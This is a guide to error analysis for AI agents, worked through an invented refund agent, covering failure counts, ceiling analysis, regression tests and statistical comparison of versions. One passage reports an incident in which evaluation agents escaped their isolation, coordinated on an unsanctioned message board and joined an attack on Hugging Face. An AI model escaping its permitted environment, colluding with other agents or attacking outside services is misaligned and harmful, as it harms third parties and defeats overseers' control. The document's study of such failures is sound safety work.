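Larger operations may need more than two levels. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tie each of four levels to a response: halt the process, have a person review the result before anyone relies on it, check a sample periodically, or handle the problem automatically. In a test on 220 runs of an early-stage system for auditing documents, their rules sent 243 findings to people and left more than 10,000 to automated tracking. But the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, so the test doesn't show that people received the findings that mattered most.

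### Rare failures that could do great harm

Some failures are so rare that a count ranks them last or misses them. If a failure never appears in 100 random runs, its true rate could still be about 3%, or 150 of the shop's 5,000 monthly requests. Suppose the agent could misplace a decimal point and refund £4,200 instead of £42.00. Making the harness reject any refund larger than the order's price takes an hour, so the developers don't need to know how often the error happens before they fix it.

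Precautions that take more work are justified only when there is some evidence that the failure can happen. hamel.dev advises provoking an error at least once before building an eval for it, so that teams don't spend time on hypothetical problems.

Early counts can predict harm poorly, as they did in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

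One agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. If there had been 20,000 runs, a random sample of 100 would have had only a 0.5% chance of including the first agent's trace. Multiplying a failure's current frequency by its harm assumes that one failure doesn't cause others, which was false here because the agents shared what they found.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't recognize its significance. It might have helped to have a rule that any escape from an agent's permitted environment, however rare, is reported straight to a named person.

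A category of failure that looked ordinary also deserved more attention. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents involved had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. Someone who only counted failures might have filed these runs under "task too hard" and missed a much more serious problem, which they would have found by reading what the agents did after they got stuck.

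### How much a repair could gain

For ordinary failures, the team also needs to know how many failed runs a fix would turn into successes. In *Carrying out error analysis*, a lesson from one of his courses, Ng calls a category's share of the errors a "ceiling" on the improvement from fixing it. Fixing the refund agent's policy check would save at most 12 runs in 100, raising the success rate from 70% to 82%.

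Ceiling analysis tests how much the whole system would gain from fixing one step. Developers replace that step's output with a correct one, let the rest of the system run, and measure the end result. Ng described the procedure in 2018 for a program that first crops a cat out of a photo and then identifies its breed. If the program still gets the breed wrong when a person has drawn the crop, the error comes from the breed identification step.

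The shop could insert the correct policy decision into its 12 failed runs and let the agent finish each one. Suppose nine runs now succeed, but the agent misstates the refund in two others and ignores a payment error in the last. The success rate rises to 79%, rather than the 82% it would reach if all 12 succeeded. The agent had never reached the second failure in those three runs, so a reviewer who recorded only first failures couldn't have seen it.

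The number of runs that first fail at a step is therefore best read as an upper bound on how many runs fixing that step would rescue. The fix can rescue more runs than that when a run's first failure wasn't the one that decided its outcome. For example, if a run makes a harmless slip in the order search and then fails because of the policy check, the count assigns it to the order search, but a better policy check would rescue it.

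Fixing a step can improve the whole system much more or less than the step's own performance suggests. *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Ng, gives an invented example of a face recognition system with 85% accuracy. Perfect background removal raises accuracy only to 85.1%, while adding perfect face detection as well raises it to 91%. Working on background removal would therefore be nearly pointless, however badly that step performs.

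*Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* (2026) reports a similar test with real agents. The researchers gave two agents exactly the right specification for each request, as if their document search were perfect. The agents still completed only 26% and 36% of their runs (78 per agent), mainly because they failed to use their tools or sent incomplete data. Improving the search would not have fixed most of these failures.

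Like other replays, ceiling analysis needs a comparison with uncorrected reruns. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, replayed failed runs from seven combinations of agent system and test, with and without correcting an erroneous step. Correction rescued between 6% and 51% of the runs, but replaying them unchanged rescued between 1% and 42%. On one set of maths problems, 49% of the runs recovered with correction and 42% without it, so most of the apparent benefit came from rerunning.

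Correction clearly helped in four of the seven combinations, adding 23 to 46 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the corrections, because a strong model repairing one step can also reveal part of the answer.

If two of the shop's 12 policy failures succeed when rerun without a correction, then correcting the policy decision accounts for about seven of the nine rescued runs. Even a successful rerun needs a quick read. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes one in which the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but wrote that it had relied on general historical patterns and lacked the required evidence.

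The opposite experiment makes one part worse. In ablative analysis, as Ng's slides describe it, a developer removes parts one at a time to see how much each contributes. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, instead gave one part of an agent's work at a time to a weaker model, using 600 simulated business tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 33% of the tasks. The rate fell to 26% when the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the tools, 23% when it filled in their arguments, and 19% when it planned what to do next. Using a weaker model for planning is therefore a poor way to save money. The experiment doesn't show whether improving on Opus's planning would help most, because it only measured the effect of making each part worse.

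### Matching the repair to the cause

Once the team has chosen a failure mode, it has to find out why the failure happens. Five common causes call for different repairs.

| Cause | Evidence in the invented refund agent | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Missing instruction | The prompt doesn't say what to do when two orders fit | Tell the agent to ask the customer |
| Faulty tool | The payment service refuses, but the harness passes on only "status 200" | Pass on the full error text |
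| Poor retrieval | A search about a broken lamp returns the rule for unwanted goods | Improve the search or reorganize the policy document |
| Wrong order of steps | The agent pays before it checks the policy | Make the harness require the check first |
| Weak model | The agent has the right rule, dates and instructions but still miscounts the days | Count the days in code, or test a stronger model |

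Developers can tell these causes apart by pasting the right rule into the prompt. If the agent then applies it, the policy search caused the failure. If the agent still applies the wrong rule, they should check the instructions and then the model.

The result may change the team's priorities. Suppose the search returned the wrong passage in five of the seven runs where the agent used the wrong policy rule, and a developer can fix the search in a day. The fix would avoid £125 of harm per 100 runs and move from sixth place to third.

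Missing information is a good thing to check for first because it is easy to supply. Vo describes an apartment leasing assistant that couldn't work out what "tomorrow" meant because its prompt didn't include the current date. hamel.dev similarly finds that many teams are disappointed when a model ignores preferences they never stated. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on the team's own examples, is usually not the first fix to try.

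### When every step looks good

In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, Ng advises developers to suspect the workflow itself if each step performs well but the whole sequence falls short of what a person would achieve. The steps may be connected too rigidly. Suppose the shop's harness allows one order per conversation, and a customer writes about two broken lamps from separate orders. The agent finds the first order, applies the right rule, pays and reports correctly, but the customer gets a refund for only one lamp, whereas a person would have handled both orders.

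Ng's usual remedy is to remove hard-coded steps and let a newer model do more. For example, a team might once have used one model to strip advertisements and menus from web pages before another wrote a report from them. A stronger model may be able to read the messy pages directly, which removes a step that could introduce errors. Teams can also let the agent decide which pages to fetch instead of using fixed rules.

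Ng made the same diagnosis in 2018 but recommended nearly the opposite fix. In his example, a self-driving car's route planner received the positions of cars and pedestrians but not the lane markings. He preferred to add a separate lane detector because feeding the raw camera image to the planner would have made its task too complex. Stronger models have since changed which fix is practical. Ng supports the newer advice with examples but no measurements, so a team should test the simpler workflow against the old one before switching.

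The advice also fits some constraints better than others. Limiting the agent to one order is meant to make its work easier, and a better model may not need that limit. But the rule that blocks refunds without a policy check limits the damage when the agent is wrong, so the shop should keep it unless it has strong evidence that the agent no longer skips the check.

### When to change the model

Husain advises against treating a new model as the main way to improve an agent and asks, "Does error analysis suggest that your model is the problem?" For example, if a payment refusal never reached the model, a better model would lack that information too.

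Cao and Liu's results give his advice some support. When they gave Haiku a list of relevant tools and a description of how work in each business area usually proceeds, its success rate rose from 14% to 38%, above the 33% that the stronger Opus achieved without this help. But Opus wrote the descriptions, and the tool lists came from the test tasks themselves, so agents facing new requests would probably gain less. With the same help, Haiku's success rate on human resources tasks fell from 9% to 4%.

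The model still mattered a great deal. Switching from Haiku to Opus raised the success rate from 14% to 33% without the added help and from 38% to 55% with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a middle-sized model, reached 53% with the help, so paying for Opus might have gained very little. A team with a reliable eval can run it on another model in an afternoon, and should. But it should supply the missing instructions and repair the tools first, or it may pay for a stronger model to work around faults it could have fixed.

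## Tracking failures as the agent changes

The shop's developers have repaired the policy search. Over the next few months they will rewrite prompts, switch models and change the returns policy, and any of these changes could bring back an old failure. They therefore need a lasting record of each failure and a test that will detect it if it recurs.

### The failure register

A failure register has one entry for each failure mode, like a software team's bug tracker. It also needs to record how often each failure occurs, because an ordinary bug is usually either present or fixed, but an agent may make the same mistake in 7% of runs before a repair and 2% afterwards. hamel.dev recommends a simpler running log of errors, lessons, fixes and the harm those fixes probably prevented. A team can also use this log to convince colleagues that the work is worthwhile.

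| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Used the wrong policy rule |
| Definition, version 1 | The agent applied a rule for another kind of return. Exclude runs in which the rule was right but the agent miscounted the days. |
| Example traces | Broken lamp refused after 20 days; unwanted rug refunded after 25 days |
| First seen | 24 November |
| Agent version | 14 |
| Rate | 7 of 100 random runs (95% interval 3% to 14%) |
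| Owner | The developer who maintains the policy search |
| Repair | Version 15 searches by the reason for the return. The old search explains five of the seven runs; the cause of the other two is unknown. |
| Test | Eight requests about damaged and unwanted goods, five runs each |
| Status | Repair released, not yet confirmed |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the agent version (its model, prompts, tool definitions, harness code and retry policy) and the versions of the tests and graders.

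The last field separates "repair released" from "confirmed" because developers easily mistake a released repair for a confirmed one. An entry can also be open, tolerated or reopened. A confirmed entry should stay in the record, because if the failure returns in six months, the old traces and repair are the best place to start.

### Turning a failure into a test

A regression test checks that something that used to work, or that a developer has fixed, still works. To make one from the broken lamp, the developers set up a test account with a lamp delivered 20 days earlier, send the agent the customer's message, and check that the refunds database shows one refund for the full price. They need to set the delivery date relative to the day of the test. With a fixed date, the lamp would be past the 30-day limit within two weeks, and the test would start failing even if the agent behaved correctly.

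The developers should first run the test on version 14, which ought to fail at least some of the time. If it never does, the test doesn't reproduce the failure. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct result that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible. When a current model fails a task on all of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard.

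Changing an agent to pass a test for one mistake can lead it to make the opposite one. If every test involves a customer who deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone will pass them all. The shop also needs a test in which the customer simply dislikes the lamp and the agent should refuse. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app, and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions that Claude could answer without one.

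Replaying recorded customer conversations, like replaying stored tool results, works as a test only while the agent behaves as it did before. Databox, which makes business analytics software, explains in *How we evaluate a multi-turn agent at Databox* that replayed conversations stop making sense within a turn or two because the recorded customer is replying to something the new agent hasn't said. Databox instead has a language model play the customer in a separate account built for testing.

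Tests last longer when they check the result instead of the steps the agent took to reach it. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026, summarized by AI Engineer, Hylak described a hypothetical team that moves its agent to a new harness and finds that 80% of its tool-specific tests are no longer helpful. Similarly, if the shop renamed `search_policy`, a test that looked for that name would fail, while a test of the refunds database would still work. Some steps matter in themselves, such as checking the policy before paying a refund, and tests for those are worth updating.

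Other tests measure abilities the agent doesn't have yet. Anthropic calls these capability evals and expects low scores at first, because low scores give developers something to improve. For example, the shop might write 20 requests from customers with broken goods in two separate orders and find that the agent handles three of the requests. Once it handles nearly all of them, the tests move into the regression suite, where the score should stay close to 100% and any drop is a warning.

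### Tests first or reading first?

Practitioners disagree about whether to write tests before they have seen an agent fail. In the hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shankar generally advise against it. They argue that a language model can fail in so many ways that developers who guess will spend time measuring problems that don't matter. They make an exception for specific constraints where it is clear in advance what counts as success, such as never mentioning a competitor.

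Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evals for planned abilities before the agent has them. It argues mainly that writing tests forces people to agree on what they want. Two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently how the agent should handle unusual cases, and writing a test exposes the difference.

Ng takes a position between these. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, he advises building a quick prototype, looking at a handful of its outputs, then writing evals for whatever seems most worrying. Full error analysis comes afterwards, because a team has to decide what counts as an error before it can analyse errors. In another letter, *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, he suggests starting with deliberately crude evals of about five examples. An eval for a refund agent, he says,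 could at first check only the call to the payment service, not the message to the customer. In *evaluations (evals)*, a lesson from his course, he advises developers to fix a problem directly if they know how, and to build an eval when the improvement will take longer.

These positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic suggests beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks "drawn from real failures", so a team has to look at failures to collect them. All three start small and expect to revise their tests as they learn. They are also discussing different kinds of tests. Husain and Shankar mostly warn against building elaborate graders for imagined failures, especially LLM judges that need 100 or more labelled examples. Anthropic's early evals are tasks with a clear definition of success.

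Disagreement remains over abilities that an agent doesn't have yet, and none of the three compares teams that worked in different orders. The refund agent suggests a reasonable division between tests written in advance and tests written after reading complaints. Before writing any prompts, the shop could specify that the right customer must receive the right amount exactly once, but it probably wouldn't have thought to test whether the agent says when the money will arrive until somebody had read the complaints.

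### Passing once and passing every time

An unchanged agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore concludes that a regression test for an agent should check whether the agent's probability of passing is high enough, which takes more than one run.

Two measures describe repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then:

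pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = *p*^*k*

If an agent succeeds on 75% of runs, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 42%. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, such as drafts of a program. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so the shop should use pass^k.

For a set of tests, a team can estimate both measures from *m* runs of each test. If test *i* succeeds *c*ᵢ times, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, the estimates are the averages over all tests of:

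pass@k: 1 − C(*m* − *c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k: C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

A test that passes 8 times in 10 therefore has an estimated pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%.

Raising the average success rate to the power *k* underestimates the share of tasks an agent solves *k* times out of *k* when some tasks are harder than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured an agent that solved 34.4% of coding tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only 0.5% of them five times out of five. The actual figure was 15.5%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts (its pass@5). A developer would want to look first at the tasks it solved only sometimes, because it had shown it could do them.

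A rule that every run must pass can be too strict for a large set of tests. An agent that passes 99% of the time, running 40 tests three times each, has only a 30% chance of passing all 120 runs. A perfect agent would have the same chance if the grader wrongly failed 1% of good runs. If the shop allows up to three failures, the 99% agent would be approved 97% of the time, but one that has slipped to 95% would also be approved 14% of the time. The shop could allow a few tolerable failures and still block the release if the agent pays even once without checking the policy.

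*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends writing down such a rule before testing a new version, so that nobody can relax it for a favoured release. If the version fails and a developer changes it, all the runs are repeated, because the earlier passes came from a different version of the agent.

### Did the repair work?

The most direct check is to read a new random sample of runs. The developers released two policy repairs together: the new search and a few lines of code to count the days. Twelve of the first 100 runs failed at the policy check, compared with 4 of 100 runs from after the release.

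This looks like a clear improvement, but chance could produce it. Fisher's exact test takes the 16 failures as given and calculates how often they would split at least this unevenly between the two samples if the repairs had changed nothing. The probability that *x* of the 16 fall in the first sample is:

P(*x*) = C(100, *x*) × C(100, 16 − *x*) / C(200, 16)

Adding the probabilities for 12 or more and for 4 or fewer gives a *p*-value of 0.065. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the shop can't rule out luck.

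| Invented samples | Policy failures before | Policy failures after | Fisher's exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs each | 12 (12%) | 4 (4%) | 0.065 |
| 300 runs each | 36 (12%) | 12 (4%) | 0.0004 |

Three times as many runs with the same rates would leave little doubt that the drop is real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 12% to 4%, the shop would need about 200 runs in each sample. It should choose both the sample size and the test in advance. The chi-squared test, a common approximation, gives a p-value of 0.037 for the smaller samples, so a team that picked its test afterwards could report the drop as significant or not.

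A *p*-value of 0.065 doesn't mean the repairs failed, either. The sensible response is to leave them in place, keep the status at "not yet confirmed", and read more runs.

The two samples may also differ for reasons unrelated to the repair. For example, December's customers may return more unwanted gifts than November's. The shop can avoid this problem with A/B testing, which sends each new customer to the old or new version at random, but it would then knowingly give some customers the worse agent.

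### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Running both versions on the same test requests can give a clearer answer from fewer runs. Here are 100 invented requests, each handled once by both versions.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 87 | 1 |
| Old version fails | 9 | 3 |

The old version again fails 12 and the new one 4. McNemar's test looks only at the ten requests where the results differ. If the repairs had changed nothing, each of the ten would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split of 9 to 1 or more uneven would happen only 2% of the time. The evidence is stronger than before because both versions faced the same easy and hard requests. For scores *x* and *y* on *n* tasks, the variance of the average difference is:

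(*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² − 2 × Cov(*x*, *y*)) / *n*

The last term in the brackets is the covariance, which measures how far the two versions' scores rise and fall together. The higher it is, the less uncertain the difference between them. The comparison works only if both versions run under the same conditions. If the shop ran the old version in November and the new one in December, the same lamp might be inside the return period for one and outside it for the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping the old version working and running it again, because outside services change too. If the old version also does worse than it used to, the cause is probably outside the agent.

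Luck can still affect a paired comparison. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare two modes of several coding agents, and notes that the test treats each outcome as fixed, so it doesn't measure how much the results would change if the agents ran again. The study therefore repeated many of its runs. In the shop's example, the one request that only the new version failed could be a new fault or bad luck, and running it five more times would help to tell which.

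Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score can vary by luck. They ran 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on 500 coding tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. Each combination's best and worst scores across the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, but setting it to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run put its code change in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

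If scores vary between rounds with standard deviation *σ*, the number of rounds each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* at the 0.05 level is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median *σ* of 1.5 points. At that level, it takes two rounds to detect a difference of five points, nine to detect two points, and 36 to detect one. Scores on a small test set vary much more than scores on their 500 tasks. If the shop had 40 tests that each passed three-quarters of the time, *σ* would be nearly seven points, so a five-point gain in a single round would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

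A single odd result can also make a configuration look better than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 overall, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one task. After three repeats of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was gone.

A clear statistical result can still be wrong if the grader is unreliable. Databox used LLM judges to compare its agent running on Claude Sonnet with versions running on two GPT-5.3 models. The judges strongly preferred the GPT versions, which also cost about a sixth as much. Before recommending a switch, the team asked colleagues to vote on conversations without knowing which model had produced them, and Sonnet clearly won. This case fits Ng's rule in *We Iterate on Models* that if a skilled person finds one version much better and the eval doesn't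 reflect this, the eval is in error.

Databox then rewrote its judges' instructions to describe more precisely what the company wanted. It warns that someone could use the same kind of edit to make a favourite model win. The blind vote gave some protection against this, because people had stated their preference before anyone changed the judges.

### How often to read again

hamel.dev suggests reading 10 to 20 traces a week, concentrating on unusual ones, and at least 100 new traces in a fuller review every two to four weeks. A new agent needs the fuller review weekly until its failures settle into a pattern, while a mature one may need it only monthly. A team should also do a full review after an incident, a rise in complaints, or a significant change such as a new model, prompt or feature. Anthropic likewise recommends reading a sample every week.

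The weekly reading helps the shop notice problems, but it's too small to measure how often they occur. If policy failures now occur in 4% of runs, 20 random traces have a 56% chance of containing at least one, so a week without any doesn't prove that the rate has fallen. To measure the rate, the shop can combine the random traces from several weeks if the agent hasn't changed in between.

hamel.dev recommends investigating a failure rate in live use when the lower end of its interval crosses a threshold. If the shop set its threshold at 4%, it would take eight policy failures in 100 random runs to trigger an investigation. This rule prevents false alarms about ordinary mistakes, but a single severe mistake, such as refunding £4,200 for a £42 kettle, should be enough to trigger an investigation.

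A team can review more runs as the agent develops. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, Ng describes starting with one or a few traces and perhaps ending with a regularly refreshed set of thousands of poor runs. The team can use that set to calculate how often each step contributes to failures.

### Tests that wear out

Some tests become wrong. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 45, a test that expects a refusal after 40 days will fail a correct agent. When one of Databox's examples gets the lowest grade, the team reads the trace before blaming the agent, and more often than not the problem is in the example, perhaps because its definition of success is vague.

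Other tests become too easy. An eval is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task, after which the score can't show further improvement. According to Anthropic, the code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, and it had to build a new eval to measure them.

hamel.dev regards a test that always passes as a candidate for retirement, while Anthropic wants regression tests to pass nearly always. The difference is mostly about cost. A few lines of code that check the refunds database can run after every change for years. An LLM judge costs money to run and needs fresh human labels, so the guide suggests running a saturated one perhaps every two weeks, or dropping it. It makes an exception for serious failures. A judge that looks for leaks of confidential information is worth running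 before every release even if it has never found one.

Tests can also lose their value when developers keep adjusting the agent to pass them. Suppose a developer adds "broken lamps may be returned within 30 days" to the prompt. The lamp test now passes, but a customer with a cracked mirror still gets a refusal. This is overfitting, and it can happen through many small changes that each seem reasonable.

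As with a judge's test set, the shop can hold back some requests and run them only before a release. It can also use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of different requests relate to each other as they should. Huo and colleagues list it among the methods that could be adapted from ordinary software. For example, changing "lamp" to "mirror" in a request about damage shouldn't change the decision, so the shop can generate new variations each time. The best check is still a fresh sample of real runs. If the test score keeps rising while the failure rate among customers stays the same, the developers are improving little besides the agent's performance on the tests.

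### When the definitions change

Criteria drift can also distort comparisons between reviews. Suppose the shop decides only after its first sample that leaving out when the money will arrive is a failure. The reviewer adds this failure to the category "misstated a completed refund" and counts 14 cases in 100 new runs, compared with 8 in the first sample, so the agent seems to have got worse. To compare the two counts fairly, the reviewer has to apply the new definition to the stored traces of the old runs.

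| Invented sample of 100 runs | Failures by the old definition | Failures by the new definition |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 19 |
| Latest | 5 | 14 |

The count has fallen under both definitions, though chance could easily explain both drops. Relabelling is more reliable if the reviewer reads old and new traces in mixed order without knowing which are which, since a reviewer who expects improvement may judge the new ones more leniently. If there isn't time to relabel, the team should start a new series of rates in the register under "definition, version 2" and leave it unconnected to the old series.

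Splitting a category causes less trouble. If the shop divided "used the wrong policy rule" into two types, it could add their counts together and compare the total with earlier months, as long as every run still got one main label. Reusing an old name for a new category would make the history misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* avoids this problem in its own catalogue of practices, where entries can be split, merged or retired but their numbers are never reused.

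After changing a definition, the team also has to retest that category's LLM judge. Replacing tests also makes it hard to compare new results with old ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends running the old and new sets side by side for a while, reporting results on the tests they share, and then measuring a new baseline. For progress over a year or more, hamel.dev suggests also tracking figures that don't depend on the tests. The shop could count how many customers write again about the same refund.

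## Whether error analysis makes agents more reliable

Reading 100 traces and sorting the failures takes days that a team could spend trying a newer model, rewriting prompts or using the agent. Error analysis is worth that time only if the agent becomes more reliable than it otherwise would have. Most published accounts show only that an agent improved after somebody analysed its errors. A few experiments compare repairs based on traces with other uses of the time, and their results are mixed.

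### Case reports

The best-known case is Nurture Boss, a company whose AI assistant answers people looking for apartments. Husain, who consulted for the company, describes how the founder's team built a simple page for viewing conversations and wrote notes beside each one. A language model turned the notes into categories, and the team labelled the conversations and counted the problems in each category. Three categories made up more than 60% of all problems: awkward replies or missing context, failures to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling. The assistant got about two thirds of requests involving dates wrong, such as a request for a tour two weeks from now. The team wrote tests for these requests and kept working until the assistant's success rate on them rose from 33% to 95%.

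A jump that large after a targeted repair is unlikely to be luck, so the repair probably worked. The case is weaker evidence for error analysis, the method that led to the repair. Misreading two dates in three would annoy nearly everyone who books a tour, so the team might have found the fault from complaints or from an hour of using the product. Husain reports percentages for date handling but not the number of requests they are based on, or how often whole conversations went well. He also gives no data for his claim that teams with a good page for viewing their data improve their products ten times faster than teams without one.

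When a team chooses its most frequent kind of failure to repair, a before-and-after comparison tends to overstate the improvement. Suppose an agent has ten kinds of failure, each with a true rate of 10%, and a team reads 50 runs. By luck, the most frequent kind will appear in about 17% of those runs on average. If the team then makes a repair that has no effect and reads another 50 runs, the rate will probably fall back towards 10%. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 33% to 95%, but it could account for many smaller gains.

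LangChain, which makes software for building and monitoring agents, has published a case with a better check. In *Better Harness*, Trivedy describes a loop in which an AI agent read the traces of failed tests, made one targeted change to the harness at a time, and checked that each change made more tests pass without breaking others. People also reviewed the changes. The loop used five tasks, and LangChain then tested the final harness on 14 tasks that the loop hadn't used.

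| Unseen tasks passed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | After | GLM-5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tools | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Asking good follow-up questions | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Many of the gains came from plain instructions, such as telling the agent not to ask for details the user had already given. The large improvement in follow-up questions is based on only six tasks. With Sonnet, four results changed, all for the better. If the new harness had made no difference, a split that uneven would happen one time in eight. With GLM-5, five results changed, all for the better, which would happen one time in sixteen. Trivedy doesn't report a second loop that saw only the test scores, so it is unclear how much the traces contributed. LangChain sells LangSmith, the product that stored the traces.

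Google's replay of 32 sessions after a diagnosis by AQuA has the same gap, since nobody repaired the same agent without the diagnosis. Some older evidence from ordinary software has it too. Chillarege and colleagues described an IBM pilot in which the mix of defects pointed to a faulty design, but they were looking back at a component whose history was already known. Their finding suggests that defect counts can identify a cause. To learn whether acting on the counts reduces defects, IBM would have needed to compare similar components whose developers didn't have the counts.

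### Surveys of people who build agents

Surveys cover more teams than case reports, but they are no better at showing cause. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 detailed case studies with a 47-question online survey conducted from July to October 2025. The researchers recruited people through a Berkeley conference and online course, a meetup on agents in production, and social networks. They received 306 valid responses and based their main results on the 86 that described an agent in live use or a pilot. If half of those 86 teams reported a practice, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 40% to 60%, even if the sample had been random.

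Surveying only agents that reached users is a reasonable way to learn how people run them, but it cannot show what got them there. Suppose 75% of the teams with deployed agents read traces. If 75% of the teams that gave up also read traces, the practice made no visible difference. If only 30% did, it may have mattered a great deal. The survey cannot distinguish these cases because it leaves out the teams that gave up.

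*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) comes closer to the question because it asked builders of software engineering agents to rate how effective various practices are, from "very ineffective" to "essential". The researchers first interviewed practitioners, then surveyed a wider group to check the findings. Of the 89 respondents, they excluded nine whose answers didn't show that they had built such agents. Most of the remaining 80 came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Their ratings measure what builders believe. A team that has spent weeks reading traces has a reason to think the work was worthwhile, and few teams have built the same agent both with and without it to compare the results.

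To link error analysis with reliability, a survey would at least have to measure each agent's reliability. The teams' own estimates would not be enough, because teams that never read their traces are the least likely to know how often their agents fail.

### Repairing failed runs

Experiments can show more about whether error analysis makes agents more reliable, because the researchers decide which runs get help. The simplest experiments give an agent a diagnosis of a task it failed and test whether it then succeeds.

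In Atla's *AI agent failures in DA-Code* (2025), a GPT-4o agent worked on data science problems and customer service requests while a critic commented on its steps. In one task, the agent left out some fighters when sorting them into weight classes because its limits weren't precise enough. After a person pointed out that the weights had two decimal places, the agent corrected its code. With human critics, the completion rate rose by up to 30 percentage points and reached 80–90%. Language models in the same role, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, barely helped. When Atla added its own list of error types to the models' prompts, the results improved by close to 10% over its basic critics.

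The experiment suggests that the agent could do many of the tasks it was failing if it got precise help at a few points. But a person who understands the task well enough to criticize a step may also be giving away part of the answer. Atla, which sells a tool for finding agent errors, chose the problems. It kept those with verified answers and clear instructions, and balanced tasks that the agent reliably got right with ones it reliably got wrong. Agents in ordinary use get many vague requests, and no one is there to criticize their steps.

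Automatic methods usually diagnose a failed run and then let the agent try again. *AgentDebug*, an ICML paper, describes a system that looks for the original error in a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback. Its error categories cover memory, reflection, planning, action and faults in the surrounding system. According to the project's code page, *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, the researchers annotated 200 failed runs of household, research and shopping tasks. The feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which could mean a rise from 20% to 25% or from 60% to 76%.

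As with ceiling analysis, a fair test compares error analysis with other ways of retrying a failed task. *AgentDebugX*, which describes a toolkit for error analysis, reports such a comparison. Its method repaired 13 of 73 failed research tasks in a single rerun, while three simpler forms of self-correction repaired between 4 and 6. The advantage is plausible, but Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of about 0.14 for 13 against 6, so chance could explain the lead over the best of the three.

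The largest comparison, in *Repair or Resample?*, tested repair methods on 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Three of the methods restarted the whole task, one with no information about the failure, one after the system had reflected on its failed answer, and one after a separate critic had reviewed that answer. Each got up to three attempts, and the best repaired 37 runs (6.9%). A fourth method used the trace to pick a suspicious step, replayed the run up to that point, and gave the agent an instruction that matched the problem there. For example, an agent that had been repeating itself was told to take an action that would make progress. This method repaired 108 runs (20.15%) with one attempt.

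A difference of 71 runs is far too large to be luck and is good evidence that information from the trace helps recover failed runs. The restarts may have been at a slight disadvantage because the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes repeated attempts more alike, though attempts still varied enough that a full rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time. Even with the trace, four in five failures remained. *DoVer* (2025), another method that intervenes in failed runs, recovered 18% and 28% of failures on two sets of tasks.

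All of these methods repair a run after someone has determined that it failed. The refund agent doesn't detect that it has wrongly refused a customer a refund, and a second attempt may come too late. Its developers want to change the agent so that the next customer gets the right answer, and testing such a change requires a different experiment.

### Repairing the agent

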